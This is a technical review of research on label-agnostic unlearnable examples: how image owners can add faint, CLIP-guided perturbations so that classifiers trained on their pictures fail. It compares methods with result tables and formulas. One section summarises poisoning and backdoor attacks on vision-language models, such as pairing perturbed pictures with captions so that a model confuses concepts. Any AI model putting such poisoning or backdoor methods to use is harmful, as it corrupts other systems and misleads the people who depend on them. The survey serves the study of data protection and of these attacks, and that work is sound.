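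Concept-level disagreement also occurs in models that generate both images and text. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers taught such models made-up names for visual concepts, such as "pectatinul" for a colour. Given the names, the models could correctly draw new combinations of the concepts, but they did poorly, sometimes no better than chance, when asked in words which colour a name stood for. A poisoner who relied on such a model's text output could get a different concept from the one the model draws.

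### How small a shift is enough

Inducing misalignment can take a much smaller movement than the size of the modality gap might suggest. Suppose CLIP compares one of the photographer's dog pictures with two texts, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The cosine similarities are 0.28 and 0.25. CLIP multiplies them by its scale factor of about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so for two classes

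$$p(\text{dog})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-100\,(\cos_{\text{dog}}-\cos_{\text{cat}})}}$$

The table shows the effect of a perturbation that moves the difference from +0.03 to −0.01. The last column uses CLIP's initial scale factor of about 14.

| Picture | Cosine with "dog" | Cosine with "cat" | Difference | Dog / cat at scale 100 | Dog / cat at scale 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28 | 0.25 | +0.03 | 95% / 5% | 61% / 39% |
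| Perturbed | 0.26 | 0.27 | −0.01 | 27% / 73% | 46% / 54% |

The scale factor makes CLIP's predictions more confident but doesn't change which text scores highest. At a given scale, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the cosines, so cosines of 0.78 and 0.75 would also give 95% and 5%. This is why a constant gap can do so little harm.

A cosine similarity of 0.28 means that the image embedding is about 74 degrees from the correct text embedding, and the wrong text is less than 2 degrees further away. If the two text embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other, rotating the image embedding by about 5 degrees is enough to produce the change in the table. CLIP's known weakness to adversarial examples suggests that faint pixel changes can often do this, but these angles don't show how large a perturbation budget is needed.

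The gap affects which direction a poisoner should move an image's embedding. If she moves it straight towards the embedding of the text "cat", part of the movement only brings it closer to texts in general. Moving it along the difference between the "cat" and "dog" text embeddings cancels whatever the two have in common. Any method that guides perturbations with text, such as the generator One for All, has the same problem.

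Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, induced misalignment by altering the vector that represents a word as it enters the text encoder, leaving the pictures unchanged. To make a vector for "sombrero", for example, they started from the vector for an unrelated word such as "strawberry" and adjusted it for 1,000 steps using eight pictures of sombreros, keeping it within a fixed distance of the starting vector. They made 4,800 vectors, one for each combination of 40 concepts, ten starting words, four distance limits and three models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images; OWL-v2, which finds objects in images; and a variant of CLIP used as a classifier.

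Performance stopped improving once the vectors could move half the distance from the starting word to its nearest neighbour. At that limit, the starting word is still the closest word. Unrelated starting words worked about as well as the concept's name.

The words "sombrero" and "strawberry" are close only at the input to CLIP's text encoder, not in the space CLIP shares between text and images. When Trabucco and colleagues removed the later layers of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the altered vector still produced strawberries. It produced a sombrero only with the last layers in place. They therefore compare these vectors to adversarial attacks.

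The transfer test by Trabucco and colleagues is more discouraging for a poisoner. They fitted a linear map between the word vectors of each pair of models. Vectors for ordinary words worked almost as well after being mapped to another model, but the altered vectors lost much of their effect. A weakness found by optimising against one model may therefore have little effect on another. The test doesn't show whether this holds for poisoning, because it used the vectors as inputs to models that were already trained, whereas a poisoned picture acts through training.

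In *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model*, Wang, Ge and Wang (2025) exploit misalignment in image generation by altering input pictures so that the output conflicts with the prompt. The attack takes place at inference time, after training, so it is not poisoning.

### From CLIP's errors to a poisoned classifier

A classifier trained from random weights, without CLIP's text encoder, has no text embeddings and so cannot have a modality gap. It also doesn't inherit CLIP's links between concepts and logos, and can learn such links only from its own training images.

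Ordinary image classifiers and vision-language models share some errors. Qraitem and colleagues cite earlier work in which both ResNet-50, an image classifier, and large vision-language models associated Chinese characters with cartons. The two often appear together in ImageNet, so a classifier trained on it could learn the association from those images alone. Other errors depend on CLIP's training data. Qu and Xie found in *Worse Together* that CLIP does worse on pairs of concepts that rarely appear together in that data. A company's classifier, trained on different images, would probably have different weaknesses.

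Artifacts that Qraitem and colleagues found on one model kept up to 90% of their effect on another, but both were vision-language models trained on large collections of captioned images. This is little evidence that artifacts would transfer as well to a network trained on only a few thousand pet photos.

So CLIP's errors harm the company's classifier only if the photographer turns what CLIP computes into patterns that recur on many pictures with the same label. If she uses CLIP only to sort her pictures and gives each group its own pattern, existing misalignment hinders her. If CLIP put 10% of the cats among the dogs and 10% of the dogs among the cats, with equal numbers of each, the two patterns would carry about 0.53 bits of information about the species instead of 1. Consistent errors would hinder her much less. If CLIP grouped every boxer dog under "athlete", all the boxers would still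 share a pattern, and it would predict "boxer" or "dog" just as well as if CLIP had named the group correctly.

Or she could use induced misalignment, pushing her dog pictures towards "cat" in CLIP's space. This resembles Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison, and it misleads in the same way only if the company's network also treats the added features as cat-like. Otherwise, the perturbations could still work as shortcuts if they look alike across the dog pictures.

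Lower accuracy alone doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. A useful control would keep CLIP's groups but replace the CLIP-guided perturbations with arbitrary patterns of the same strength, such as Yu and colleagues' random mosaics. If accuracy fell just as far, CLIP's grouping would be enough to explain the drop without text-image misalignment.

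## Experiments with perturbations shared by similar images

A photographer who doesn't know a company's labels could use a model such as CLIP to sort her pictures into groups, then add the same pattern to every picture in a group. *Unlearnable Clusters*, which Jiaming Zhang, Xingjun Ma and colleagues published in 2023, tested this approach and introduced the label-agnostic problem, in which the poisoner treats a dataset as having $m$ classes and the trainer uses $n$.

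The team concluded that existing methods become ineffective when the two sets of labels differ. Under the shortcut account, the failure should be less severe than this when a trainer only merges classes, because a breed pattern still predicts the species.

Later researchers treat the method as the reference point for this problem. Li and colleagues list only two methods that make image-classification data unlearnable without needing labels: this one and the later One for All. *TextCloak* (2026), which makes unlearnable text for language models, credits the method with relaxing the requirement that both sides use identical classes. Three other teams have rerun the method, with more mixed results than the original's.

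### From clusters to patterns

The method needs a surrogate model that turns each picture into a vector of features. It then takes four steps:

1. Feed every picture $x$ to the surrogate $f_s$ and keep its feature vector $f_s(x)$, ignoring the surrogate's classification layer.
2. Sort the vectors into $p$ clusters $C_1,\dots,C_p$ with k-means. This algorithm starts from $p$ trial centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. Call the final centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_p$.
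3. Shuffle the centres, so that each cluster gets the centre of a different cluster as its target.
4. For each cluster, train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a perturbation. The perturbation should move the features of every picture in the cluster towards the target centre.

For cluster $i$, the objective can be written as

$$\min_{\theta_i}\ \sum_{x\in C_i} d\big(f_s(x+\delta_i),\ \mu_{g(i)}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \delta_i=G(\sigma;\theta_i),\quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

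Here $G$ is the generator, $\theta_i$ its parameters for this cluster, $\sigma$ its random input and $\delta_i$ the perturbation it produces. The shuffle $g$ gives the index of the cluster whose centre is the target, and $d$ measures how far the perturbed features are from that centre. The budget $\epsilon$ was 16/255, twice what Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues each used in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The objective resembles that of Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison, but it uses no label $y$ and targets a wrong cluster centre instead of a wrong class.

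In their conference slides for *Unlearnable Clusters*, the researchers describe the clusters as first "aggregated" and then "spun". Spinning moves each cluster to another's place, and aggregating draws its pictures together. A short calculation shows how the two differ. Suppose $d$ is the squared distance and the perturbation shifts every feature vector in the cluster by the same amount $s$. Then

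$$\sum_{x\in C_i}\|f_s(x)+s-\mu_{g(i)}\|^2=\sum_{x\in C_i}\|f_s(x)-\mu_i\|^2+|C_i|\,\|\mu_i+s-\mu_{g(i)}\|^2$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of pictures in the cluster. The best shift is $s=\mu_{g(i)}-\mu_i$, which makes the last term zero. The cluster is then centred on the wrong point, but its pictures are as spread out as before. To lower the loss further, the perturbation must make the pictures look more alike to the surrogate by drowning out what distinguishes them.

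The slides cite earlier work on universal adversarial perturbations as a reason to think one pattern can do this. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that fools a trained model when added to almost any image. It can overwrite the image's own features, and it also carries features of its own that a model recognises without the image.

Suppose one of the photographer's clusters contains mostly long-haired cats and its target is the centre of a cluster of terriers. Every picture in the first cluster gets the same pattern, which makes the surrogate represent the cats as similar to terriers. If a company labels the pictures "cat" or "dog", the pattern predicts "cat". A network trained on those pictures may then classify clean terriers as cats if it also represents the pattern as similar to terriers.

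### CLIP as the surrogate

The team used two surrogates, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labelled photos and CLIP's image encoder. According to their slides, it matters how well a surrogate represents images and how much of the visual world its training data cover. A network trained to tell apart ImageNet's thousand categories may not capture distinctions that those categories don't require, which would make its clusters less useful for, say, restaurant dishes. The researchers proposed CLIP specifically to make the perturbations work on more diverse images.

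In the example commands in the code for *Unlearnable Clusters*, the CLIP surrogate is "cliprn50", the version of CLIP whose image encoder is a modified ResNet-50. It therefore differs from the ImageNet ResNet-50 much more in training data and training method than in architecture.

The method extracts image features, clusters them and moves them towards other image features, without using CLIP's text encoder. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *One for All* that this leaves CLIP's connection between images and text unused. The experiments are therefore evidence that CLIP's image encoder can serve as a surrogate, but they do not test whether disagreement between CLIP's text and image concepts helps a poisoner.

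Text could still have helped indirectly, since captions shaped what the image encoder learned. Comparing CLIP with an image-only model trained on the same pictures would test this. If both worked equally well, the breadth of the pictures could by itself explain CLIP's advantage over the ImageNet model.

### Accuracy with the datasets' own labels

The method never sees any labels, so even a test with a dataset's standard labels gives some evidence of whether it can work without them. The original results include tests on Pets, which has the same 37 cat and dog breeds as the photographer's pictures, and Flowers102, which has 102 kinds of flower. Networks trained on the perturbed pictures reached 12.21% accuracy on clean pictures from Pets and 35.55% on clean pictures from Flowers102. Random guessing would score about 3% and 1%.

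Zhu, Lyngaas and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests in *Scale-up Unlearnable Examples Learning with High-Performance Computing* and added another flower dataset and three sets of medical images. They tested whether larger batches (more images per training step) would make the perturbations stronger. They ran the method on 48 graphics processors of the Summit supercomputer, varying the batch size from 1,536 to 49,152 images and keeping the number of clusters fixed.

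| Dataset | Clean training | Poisoned training, lowest to highest across batch sizes | Original result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 55.40% | 16.00–20.58% | 12.21% |
| Flowers102 | 78.24% | 36.45–42.13% | 35.55% |
| Flowers | 71.24% | 44.22–59.29% | – |
| Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | 91.65% | 47.62–73.21% | – |
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 81.03% | 55.68–64.79% | – |
| Organ scans (OrganMNIST-A) | 95.12% | 53.72–71.21% | – |

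The rerun supports the main claim for Pets and Flowers102, since accuracy fell by more than 34 points on both at every batch size. But none of the twelve runs on these two datasets matched the original result. On the medical images, the networks kept well over half of their clean accuracy in almost every run, so the method would not stop an unauthorised trainer from making use of a hospital's scans.

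Larger batches did not reliably help. On blood cells, accuracy went from 60.71% to 47.62%, 62.49% and 73.21% as the batch size doubled three times, then fell to 54.36%. Zhu, Lyngaas and colleagues conclude that each dataset needs its own batch size. Changes this irregular could also be ordinary variation between runs, in which case the batch size that did best on a dataset would have done so by chance.

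The example settings in the original code use ten clusters for Pets, which has 37 breeds. The ten patterns can carry at most $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits, while identifying one of 37 equally common breeds takes about 5.2. A classifier that saw only the patterns could get at most 10/37, or 27%, of its training labels right. To do better, the network has to use or memorise the pictures themselves.

Accuracy on clean pictures can still collapse. A network might use the pattern to pick the cluster and the animal's appearance to pick the breed within it. Clean test pictures have no pattern, and if the network then guessed at random among ten equally large clusters, it would name the breed correctly at most 10% of the time, even if it never confused two breeds from the same cluster. With ten clusters, the 16% to 21% accuracy in the rerun would suggest that the network also learned something about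 how the clusters differ in appearance. This is only a rough model, but it explains how a few patterns could do so much damage on a dataset with many classes.

Results are much weaker on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equally small images. *T2UE* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images scored 79.41%, compared with 90.34% after clean training. On CIFAR-100 it scored 41.38%, compared with 65.98%. Error-minimising noise, which is made with the labels, lowered the scores to 11.57% and 1.07%. Yu and colleagues' mosaics, which need labels but no surrogate, lowered them to 17.00% and 1.89%.

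The damage also depended on which network the trainer used. GoogLeNet lost 29 points on CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 lost 4 and VGG-11 lost less than 1. Ma and colleagues report that the training loss fell much as it does on clean images. An effective shortcut would have made it fall much faster. They interpret this as a failure to make the data unlearnable.

Xingjun Ma and Yu-Gang Jiang worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the poor result. However, they were using it as a baseline for a new method, with a ResNet surrogate instead of CLIP. The number of clusters matters a great deal here too, because with ten clusters on CIFAR-100, the patterns alone could predict at most 10% of the training labels. The budget for their own method was 8/255, and if they applied the same limit to the older method, its perturbations were half as strong as in the original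 experiments.

The original team also reported that their perturbations were effective on Microsoft Azure and Baidu PaddlePaddle. This is a useful test against an unknown trainer, because a poisoner who targets a commercial platform can't choose a surrogate to match it. It is less useful for explaining why the method works, because outsiders can't hold the platform's model and training recipe fixed while changing one thing at a time. Providers also update their systems, so perturbations that worked in 2023 may not work now.

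### Accuracy after the labels change

Chen and colleagues reran the method with CLIP as the surrogate and then changed the labels. For each of five datasets, they embedded the class names with CLIP's text encoder, used k-means to sort the names into 20 groups, and made each group a new class. In Pets, for example, 20 groups of breeds replaced the 37 original breeds.

They changed two other things as well. They made the perturbations on ImageNet and applied them to the five datasets, using CLIP's image embeddings to decide which cluster each new picture belonged to. They also reduced the budget to 8/255. These are the results for a ResNet-18:

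| Dataset | Original classes | Clean, original labels | Poisoned, original labels | Clean, 20 new labels | Poisoned, 20 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 37 | 43.68% | 13.79% | 42.16% | 19.51% |
| Flowers | 102 | 84.47% | 62.34% | 75.67% | 62.34% |
| Cars | 196 | 40.43% | 7.30% | 56.95% | 19.98% |
| Food | 101 | 65.45% | 47.84% | 62.96% | 43.67% |
| SUN (scenes) | 397 | 50.40% | 34.20% | 56.14% | 41.55% |

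On average, poisoning lowered performance by 23.8 points with the original labels and 21.4 with the new ones. The drop was larger with the new labels on Cars and Food, and smaller on the other three datasets. So changing the labels in this way did little to protect the trainer, as expected from the information argument when labels group similar concepts. However, the perturbations were fairly weak on Flowers, Food and SUN under both sets of labels.

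Clean accuracy fell on Pets, Flowers and Food after classes were merged, by almost nine points on Flowers. Merging should not make a task harder, because a network that predicts the right breed also gets the right group, so small differences in the table deserve little weight. The two poisoned results for Flowers are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

Chen and colleagues also tested two methods that were not designed for changing labels. Contrastive Poisoning targets models that learn from images without labels. Transferable Unlearnable Examples is meant to stay effective across training methods and datasets. The next table gives average accuracy over the five datasets with the 20 new labels.

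| Trainer's network | Clean | Unlearnable Clusters with CLIP | Contrastive Poisoning | Transferable Unlearnable Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 63.5% | 38.4% | 28.9% | 28.5% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 62.5% | 36.6% | 32.3% | 31.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 56.9% | 31.7% | 30.1% | 30.5% |
| VGG16 | 53.4% | 18.7% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Vision transformer | 42.5% | 20.5% | 28.9% | 28.3% |

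Unlearnable Clusters did the most damage on only two of the six networks. The other two methods still cut accuracy substantially after the labels changed, so poison made for one label set can work under another.

But the comparison may be unfair to Unlearnable Clusters. Chen and colleagues say that Transferable Unlearnable Examples needs a class label to choose each picture's perturbation, and a label-agnostic poisoner wouldn't have one. They also say that the Unlearnable Clusters generator takes the picture as an input, so the perturbation varies between pictures, whereas the original team's slides specify one fixed perturbation per cluster. The version of Unlearnable Clusters they tested may therefore differ from the original.

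VGG networks were among the most resistant in Ma and colleagues' tests but among the most vulnerable here. An owner therefore can't conclude from either set of results that an architecture is generally safe or unsafe for a trainer.

The new labels also came from clustering CLIP's own embeddings of the class names, which groups similar classes together. Labels for whether a picture was taken indoors or outdoors, or whether the animal in it was asleep, would be a harder test because they need not follow those clusters.

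### Objections to clustering

Chen and colleagues object that clustering is unstable, because k-means can produce different groups from different starting centres. This is less serious for the photographer than it sounds, because she clusters her pictures once, before releasing them, and the trainer never needs to reproduce the result. Two different groupings could work equally well if each puts together pictures that are likely to share a label. But instability makes the outcome harder to predict, and she can't check it against labels she doesn't know.

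Choosing $p$, the number of clusters, is a more basic problem. With too few clusters, the patterns can't predict fine labels, and with too many, each pattern appears on too few pictures for a network to learn it easily. According to Chen and colleagues, the original work found that more clusters can overlap better with the original labels. When they tried 10 to 30 clusters on their class names, the standard measures of cluster quality generally improved as the number grew. A poisoner still can't determine the best number from these findings, because it depends on how finely the trainer will label the pictures.

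Chen and colleagues' experiment also depends on k-means, which they used to create the new labels. They chose 20 groups as a compromise, because more groups would have resembled the original classes too closely to count as a real change. A different number could have changed the results for every method they compared.

Their last objection is that the method takes a lot of computation, because it trains a separate generator for each cluster. Zhu, Lyngaas and colleagues also found this demanding, so they used a supercomputer. They had to rewrite the surrogate's feature extractor because the original code let the copies on different processors become inconsistent. But their results were never stronger than those of the original work, which ran on a single workstation, so a poisoner probably gains little from using a supercomputer.

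The photographer would also do most of the computation only once. With one fixed pattern per cluster, she can discard the generators after training. For each new picture, she can find the nearest cluster centre and add that cluster's stored pattern. This works as long as the new pictures resemble the old ones. If she started photographing horses, each horse would go to whichever cat or dog cluster was closest. If the horses were spread over several clusters, their patterns would be poor predictors of the label "horse".

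## Experiments with concepts named in text

CLIP's text encoder can turn the word "horse" into an embedding without any horse pictures from the photographer, which the clustering method needs. The embeddings of horse pictures will usually be closer to it than to those of most other texts. She could use texts to determine which concept each picture shows and how to perturb it. She could also use texts as targets, moving a horse picture's embedding away from "horse" and towards an unrelated text.

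Such a push causes text-image misalignment, which is easy to induce in a model that is already trained. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) changed images too slightly for people to notice, yet made their embeddings match those of unrelated texts. This worked every time, with texts and images from several sources. It doesn't show that a classifier trained on such images would fail.

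No published study appears to have built label-agnostic poison directly on the disagreement between CLIP's text and image concepts and tested it on supervised classifiers. Two methods come close. One for All, by Chen and colleagues, pushes images away from their matching texts, and its tests include changed labels. T2UE, by Ma and colleagues, makes perturbations from text descriptions alone, but it pulls each image towards its own description, and its classifier tests keep the original labels.

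### One generator for every concept

Chen and colleagues start from the observation that a picture of a dog could belong to a collection of animal photos or of chat stickers, with the label "dog" or "animal", and would show a dog in every case. They therefore trained a single generator to respond to the concept in a picture. Training repeats four steps:

1. Encode the picture $x$ with CLIP's image encoder $E_I$. Give the generator $G$ both the picture and its embedding, and let it produce a perturbation $\delta=G(E_I(x),x;\theta)$ within a budget of 8/255.
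2. Add the perturbation to the picture and encode the result, which gives $u'=E_I(x+\delta)$.
3. Compare $u'$ with the embeddings of many texts. Take the least similar text as the "opposite concept" $\hat v$, and the $k$ most similar texts as the "similar concepts" $\tilde v_1,\dots,\tilde v_k$.
4. Adjust the generator's parameters $\theta$ so that $u'$ moves towards the opposite concept and away from the similar ones.

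The loss for the last step is

$$\mathcal L=d(u',\hat v)-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}d(u',\tilde v_j)$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Chen and colleagues write that they use cosine similarity for $d$. Taken literally, this would pull pictures towards the concepts they already show, so $d$ is presumably one minus the cosine similarity. If all embeddings have length one and $\bar v$ is the mean of the similar texts' embeddings, the loss becomes

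$$\mathcal L=(1-\lambda)-u'\cdot(\hat v-\lambda\bar v)$$

The generator therefore moves a picture's embedding along the difference between two text embeddings. This largely avoids the modality gap problem that arises when a poisoner uses a text embedding itself as the target, because any constant vector that all text embeddings share cancels when $\lambda=1$ and mostly cancels when $\lambda$ is close to 1.

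Suppose a horse picture has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with its similar concepts and 0.10 with its opposite. With $\lambda=1$, the loss is 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18. A perturbation that changes the similarities to −0.10 and 0.20 lowers the loss to 0.80 − 1.10 = −0.30. In the experiments, similarity to the similar concepts also ended below zero. Chen and colleagues tried one to ten similar concepts and chose five, which gave the lowest similarity.

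The third step needs a list of candidate texts, which the poisoner has to supply because CLIP can embed any text. Chen and colleagues don't specify the list and mention only the text embeddings "provided by CLIP". The choice of texts could matter a lot. If one text were the least similar to nearly every picture, the generator would pull all pictures the same way, and the pull would carry no information about their labels. The concepts also depend on the perturbed picture instead of the original. Once the generator has pushed a picture of a horse away from "horse", the closest text might be "camel", and the generator would then push the picture away from that.

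Text affects the generator only during training. A poisoner who uses the finished generator needs CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, and never has to name the concept in a picture. CLIP still serves as a surrogate model, because the generator is trained to change CLIP's embeddings, although Chen and colleagues say that their method eliminates the surrogate.

Most of the computation happens before the photographer gets involved. Chen and colleagues trained the generator for 200 passes through ImageNet, or about 256 million pictures counting repeats, on a server with four consumer graphics cards. Somebody else could train and publish the generator. The photographer would then run it once per picture, with no clustering and no retraining when she starts to photograph horses.

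### Accuracy under original and new labels

Chen and colleagues tested One for All and Unlearnable Clusters on the same five datasets with the same two sets of labels. The accuracy of ResNet-18 on clean pictures was as follows:

| Dataset | Clusters, original labels | One for All, original labels | Clusters, 20 new labels | One for All, 20 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 13.79% | 3.10% | 19.51% | 7.24% |
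| Flowers | 62.34% | 15.15% | 62.34% | 29.58% |
| Cars | 7.30% | 6.69% | 19.98% | 19.21% |
| Food | 47.84% | 17.18% | 43.67% | 19.19% |
| SUN (scenes) | 34.20% | 16.01% | 41.55% | 28.74% |

One for All lowered average accuracy by 45.3 points with the original labels and 38.0 points with the new ones. For clusters, the drops were 23.8 and 21.4 points. One for All lost more of its effect when the labels changed, but it was still much stronger.

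Its average test accuracy rose from 11.6% to 20.8% after the change. Some of this rise comes from easier guessing, since random guessing would average about 1% across the five original label sets and 5% with 20 labels. Merging labels also removes some errors, because a network that confuses two similar breeds is right if both now share a label. Accuracy on Pets stayed close to chance under both label sets, but on Flowers and SUN it was almost 30% with the new labels, so those networks had clearly learned something useful about clean pictures.

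Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the new labels on five other networks. These are the average losses across the five datasets:

| Trainer's network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with One for All | Points lost, clusters | Points lost, One for All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.8% | 20.8% | 21.4 | 38.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 63.5% | 24.3% | 25.1 | 39.2 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 62.5% | 20.8% | 25.9 | 41.7 |
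| ResNet-50 | 56.9% | 17.1% | 25.2 | 39.8 |
| VGG16 | 53.4% | 12.9% | 34.7 | 40.4 |
| Vision transformer | 42.5% | 12.7% | 22.0 | 29.8 |

They suggest that larger networks are more vulnerable because they extract features better. Accuracy after poisoning was lower on the three larger networks, at the bottom of the table, but those networks were also less accurate on clean data. Five of the six networks lost almost the same number of accuracy points, and the vision transformer lost the fewest.

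One for All beat clusters in 25 of the 30 combinations of network and dataset. All five exceptions were on Cars. With MobileNetV2, for instance, One for All reduced accuracy on Cars to 25.32%, while clusters reduced it to 7.98%. Chen and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the small number of cars in ImageNet and the need to resize pictures. But they made the cluster perturbations on ImageNet too, so the shortage of cars doesn't explain why clusters did better.

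The method also worked less well on small images. The generator takes 224×224 pixel images, while CIFAR images are 32×32. After resizing, the perturbations cut test accuracy by 58.5% on CIFAR-10 and 70.1% on CIFAR-100, but Contrastive Poisoning and Transferable Unlearnable Examples both reduced it more.

This is the best available evidence that a text-guided method can still work when the labels change. The test is biased in the method's favour, though, because the new labels come from CLIP's text space, which also guided the generator. Classes with similar names are likely to have similar nearest and farthest texts, and therefore similar perturbations. When such classes are merged into one label, their perturbations still predict that label.

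### Perturbations made from descriptions

Ma and colleagues addressed a different problem. People who lack the hardware to perturb their private pictures could upload them to a service that does it, but that would expose the pictures they want to protect. With T2UE, a user sends only a text description, receives a pattern, and adds it to the picture herself.

The generator comes from an earlier network that drew pictures from text. It starts from random numbers $z$ and builds up an image-sized pattern in stages. At each stage, the embedding $e$ of the description rescales and shifts the intermediate features $h$:

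$$h\ \longrightarrow\ \gamma(e)\,\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}+\beta(e)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the features, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are small networks that turn the embedding into a scale and a shift. The description therefore affects the pattern at every level of detail. Different random numbers give different patterns for the same description.

To train the generator, Ma and colleagues used MSCOCO, a public collection of photos with captions. They added each pattern to its photo and measured CLIP's contrastive loss with both of CLIP's encoders frozen:

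$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E\Big[\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}\big(\{E_I(x_i+\delta_i)\},\{E_T(t_i)\}\big)\Big],\qquad \delta_i=G(E_T(t_i),z_i;\theta)$$

where $E_T$ is the text encoder and $t_i$ is the caption of photo $x_i$. Minimising this loss moves a perturbed photo closer to its own caption and further from the others. One caption in the paper describes the aim as minimising image-text similarity, but the formula and the accompanying explanation both require the reverse.

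T2UE is a version of error-minimising noise in which a caption replaces the label. It makes the training images easier for CLIP to match to their captions by reducing text-image misalignment in CLIP's embedding space, whereas One for All increases that misalignment.

Ma and colleagues ran the classification tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They kept the text template and the random numbers fixed for each class to produce class-wise noise, and varied both to produce sample-wise noise. With the stronger of two generators, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.34% to 10.02% with class-wise noise and 13.76% with sample-wise noise. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 65.98% to 1.08% and 1.82%, respectively.

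These results are about as strong as any in the field, but they don't show that T2UE is label-agnostic, because the texts named the same classes that the networks were trained to recognize. With a fixed text and fixed random numbers, each class gets its own pattern, and Huang and colleagues had already found that even random class-wise patterns disrupt training.

In CLIP's embedding space, a pattern made from "a photo of a cat" makes images more similar to cats. If a new network could recognise the same cat-like features, training on them with the label "cat" should help it recognise cats in clean images, but its accuracy was at chance. The network probably used the pattern as an arbitrary code for the label, and the features that make the pattern cat-like to CLIP were of little use for recognising real cats.

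Partial poisoning had a surprisingly large effect. When Ma and colleagues perturbed 20% of CIFAR-10 with class-wise noise, accuracy dropped to 79.46%, and with 80% perturbed it was 68.44%. Losing a fifth of the training images would normally lower accuracy by much less than 11 points. Such an effect would make T2UE useful to an attacker as well as an owner, but confirming it would require a figure for a network trained on the clean images alone, and there is none.

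The trained generator took 0.3 hours to make noise for Flickr8k, a set of about 8,000 captioned photos, compared with 1.1 hours for error-minimising noise. The 0.3 hours can't include training the generator, which took 300 or 500 passes through its data.

In a label-agnostic version, the photographer could describe a picture as "a beagle asleep on a sofa", and the resulting pattern might carry information about the breed, pose and setting. If the pattern depends only on the description $T$ and random numbers, then by the shortcut argument, it can carry up to $I(T;Y)$ bits about the label $Y$, possibly more than a single named concept would provide. But all of this information would have to fit in one faint pattern, in a form that a network can easily pick up. Nobody appears to have tried this with classifiers.

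Ma and colleagues varied the descriptions when training new CLIP models, using machine-written captions. It is hard to draw conclusions from this test because the models trained on clean data did so badly. On Flickr30k, a larger set of captioned photos, the clean models ranked a correct caption in the top ten for only 8.1% of pictures, and T2UE lowered this to 3.0%. On Flickr8k, the figure was 5.4% without T2UE and 5.6% with it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that vague or ambiguous descriptions may weaken T2UE's effect.

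### Poisoning models that learn from captions

Research on models trained with captions uses "misalignment" more literally. *Shadowcast* (2024) describes attacks on models that answer questions about pictures. To make such a model mistake concept A for concept B, the attacker takes pictures of B, alters them faintly so that the model represents them like pictures of A, and pairs them with texts that correctly describe B. A person checking the pairs finds nothing wrong, but the model learns to associate A with the words for B. Attackers can use the same method on image generators. In earlier versions, the attacker chose concepts and pictures at random. *MP-Nav* (Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) made the attacks stronger by picking pairs of similar concepts and more robust pictures. None of these attacks is label-agnostic, because the attacker chooses the two concepts in advance and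 supplies text that serves as a label.

Some attacks change only the text or the labels. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) puts misleading statements into natural-sounding captions, and *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) generates harmful texts for CLIP's training data. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) extracts concepts from CLIP's latent space and relabels pictures that already contain them, so that the concept itself becomes a backdoor trigger. A photographer can't use any of these attacks against a company that ignores her captions and attaches its own labels.

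### What text guidance adds

One for All's advantage over clusters is large, but the two methods differ in much more than their use of text. Chen and colleagues also made the generator deeper, gave it CLIP's image embedding as an extra input, and used one generator for all of ImageNet instead of one for each cluster. Any of these changes could have produced some or all of the improvement. They did not test One for All without the text, and the only component they varied was the number of similar concepts.

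An experiment that isolates the text would keep the generator, its inputs, the training pictures and the budget, and change only the target:

| Target for each picture | What the comparison with One for All would test |
|---|---|
| The average image embedding of pictures showing the opposite concept | Whether text is a better guide than image features |
| A fixed but arbitrary direction for each concept | Whether the meaning of the target matters |
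| The text for the concept the picture already shows | Whether the harm requires misalignment |

Ma and colleagues provide a rougher comparison by testing Yu and colleagues' mosaics, which use neither text nor a trained model, on the same networks as T2UE. Both methods had the correct classes, T2UE through the texts and the mosaics through the labels. The figures below are for sample-wise noise from the generator used in the results above.

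| Trainer's network | T2UE, CIFAR-10 | Mosaics, CIFAR-10 | T2UE, CIFAR-100 | Mosaics, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13.76% | 17.00% | 1.82% | 1.89% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.97% | 13.06% | 1.36% | 1.79% |
| VGG-11 | 28.43% | 18.94% | 9.55% | 4.19% |
| VGG-13 | 19.73% | 15.68% | 6.32% | 3.43% |
| GoogLeNet | 11.44% | 17.81% | 1.94% | 10.00% |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.21% | 13.42% | 3.06% | 2.12% |

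T2UE did more damage in seven of the twelve cases and the mosaics in five. So when the poisoner knows the classes, text guidance adds little over simple random blocks. It may still help a poisoner who doesn't know the classes, because a description can tell her which pictures belong together. This benefit is separate from misalignment, and she might get it equally well by using CLIP to sort pictures by text and giving each group a mosaic. Comparing this method with One for All at a given budget would be informative and take little compute.

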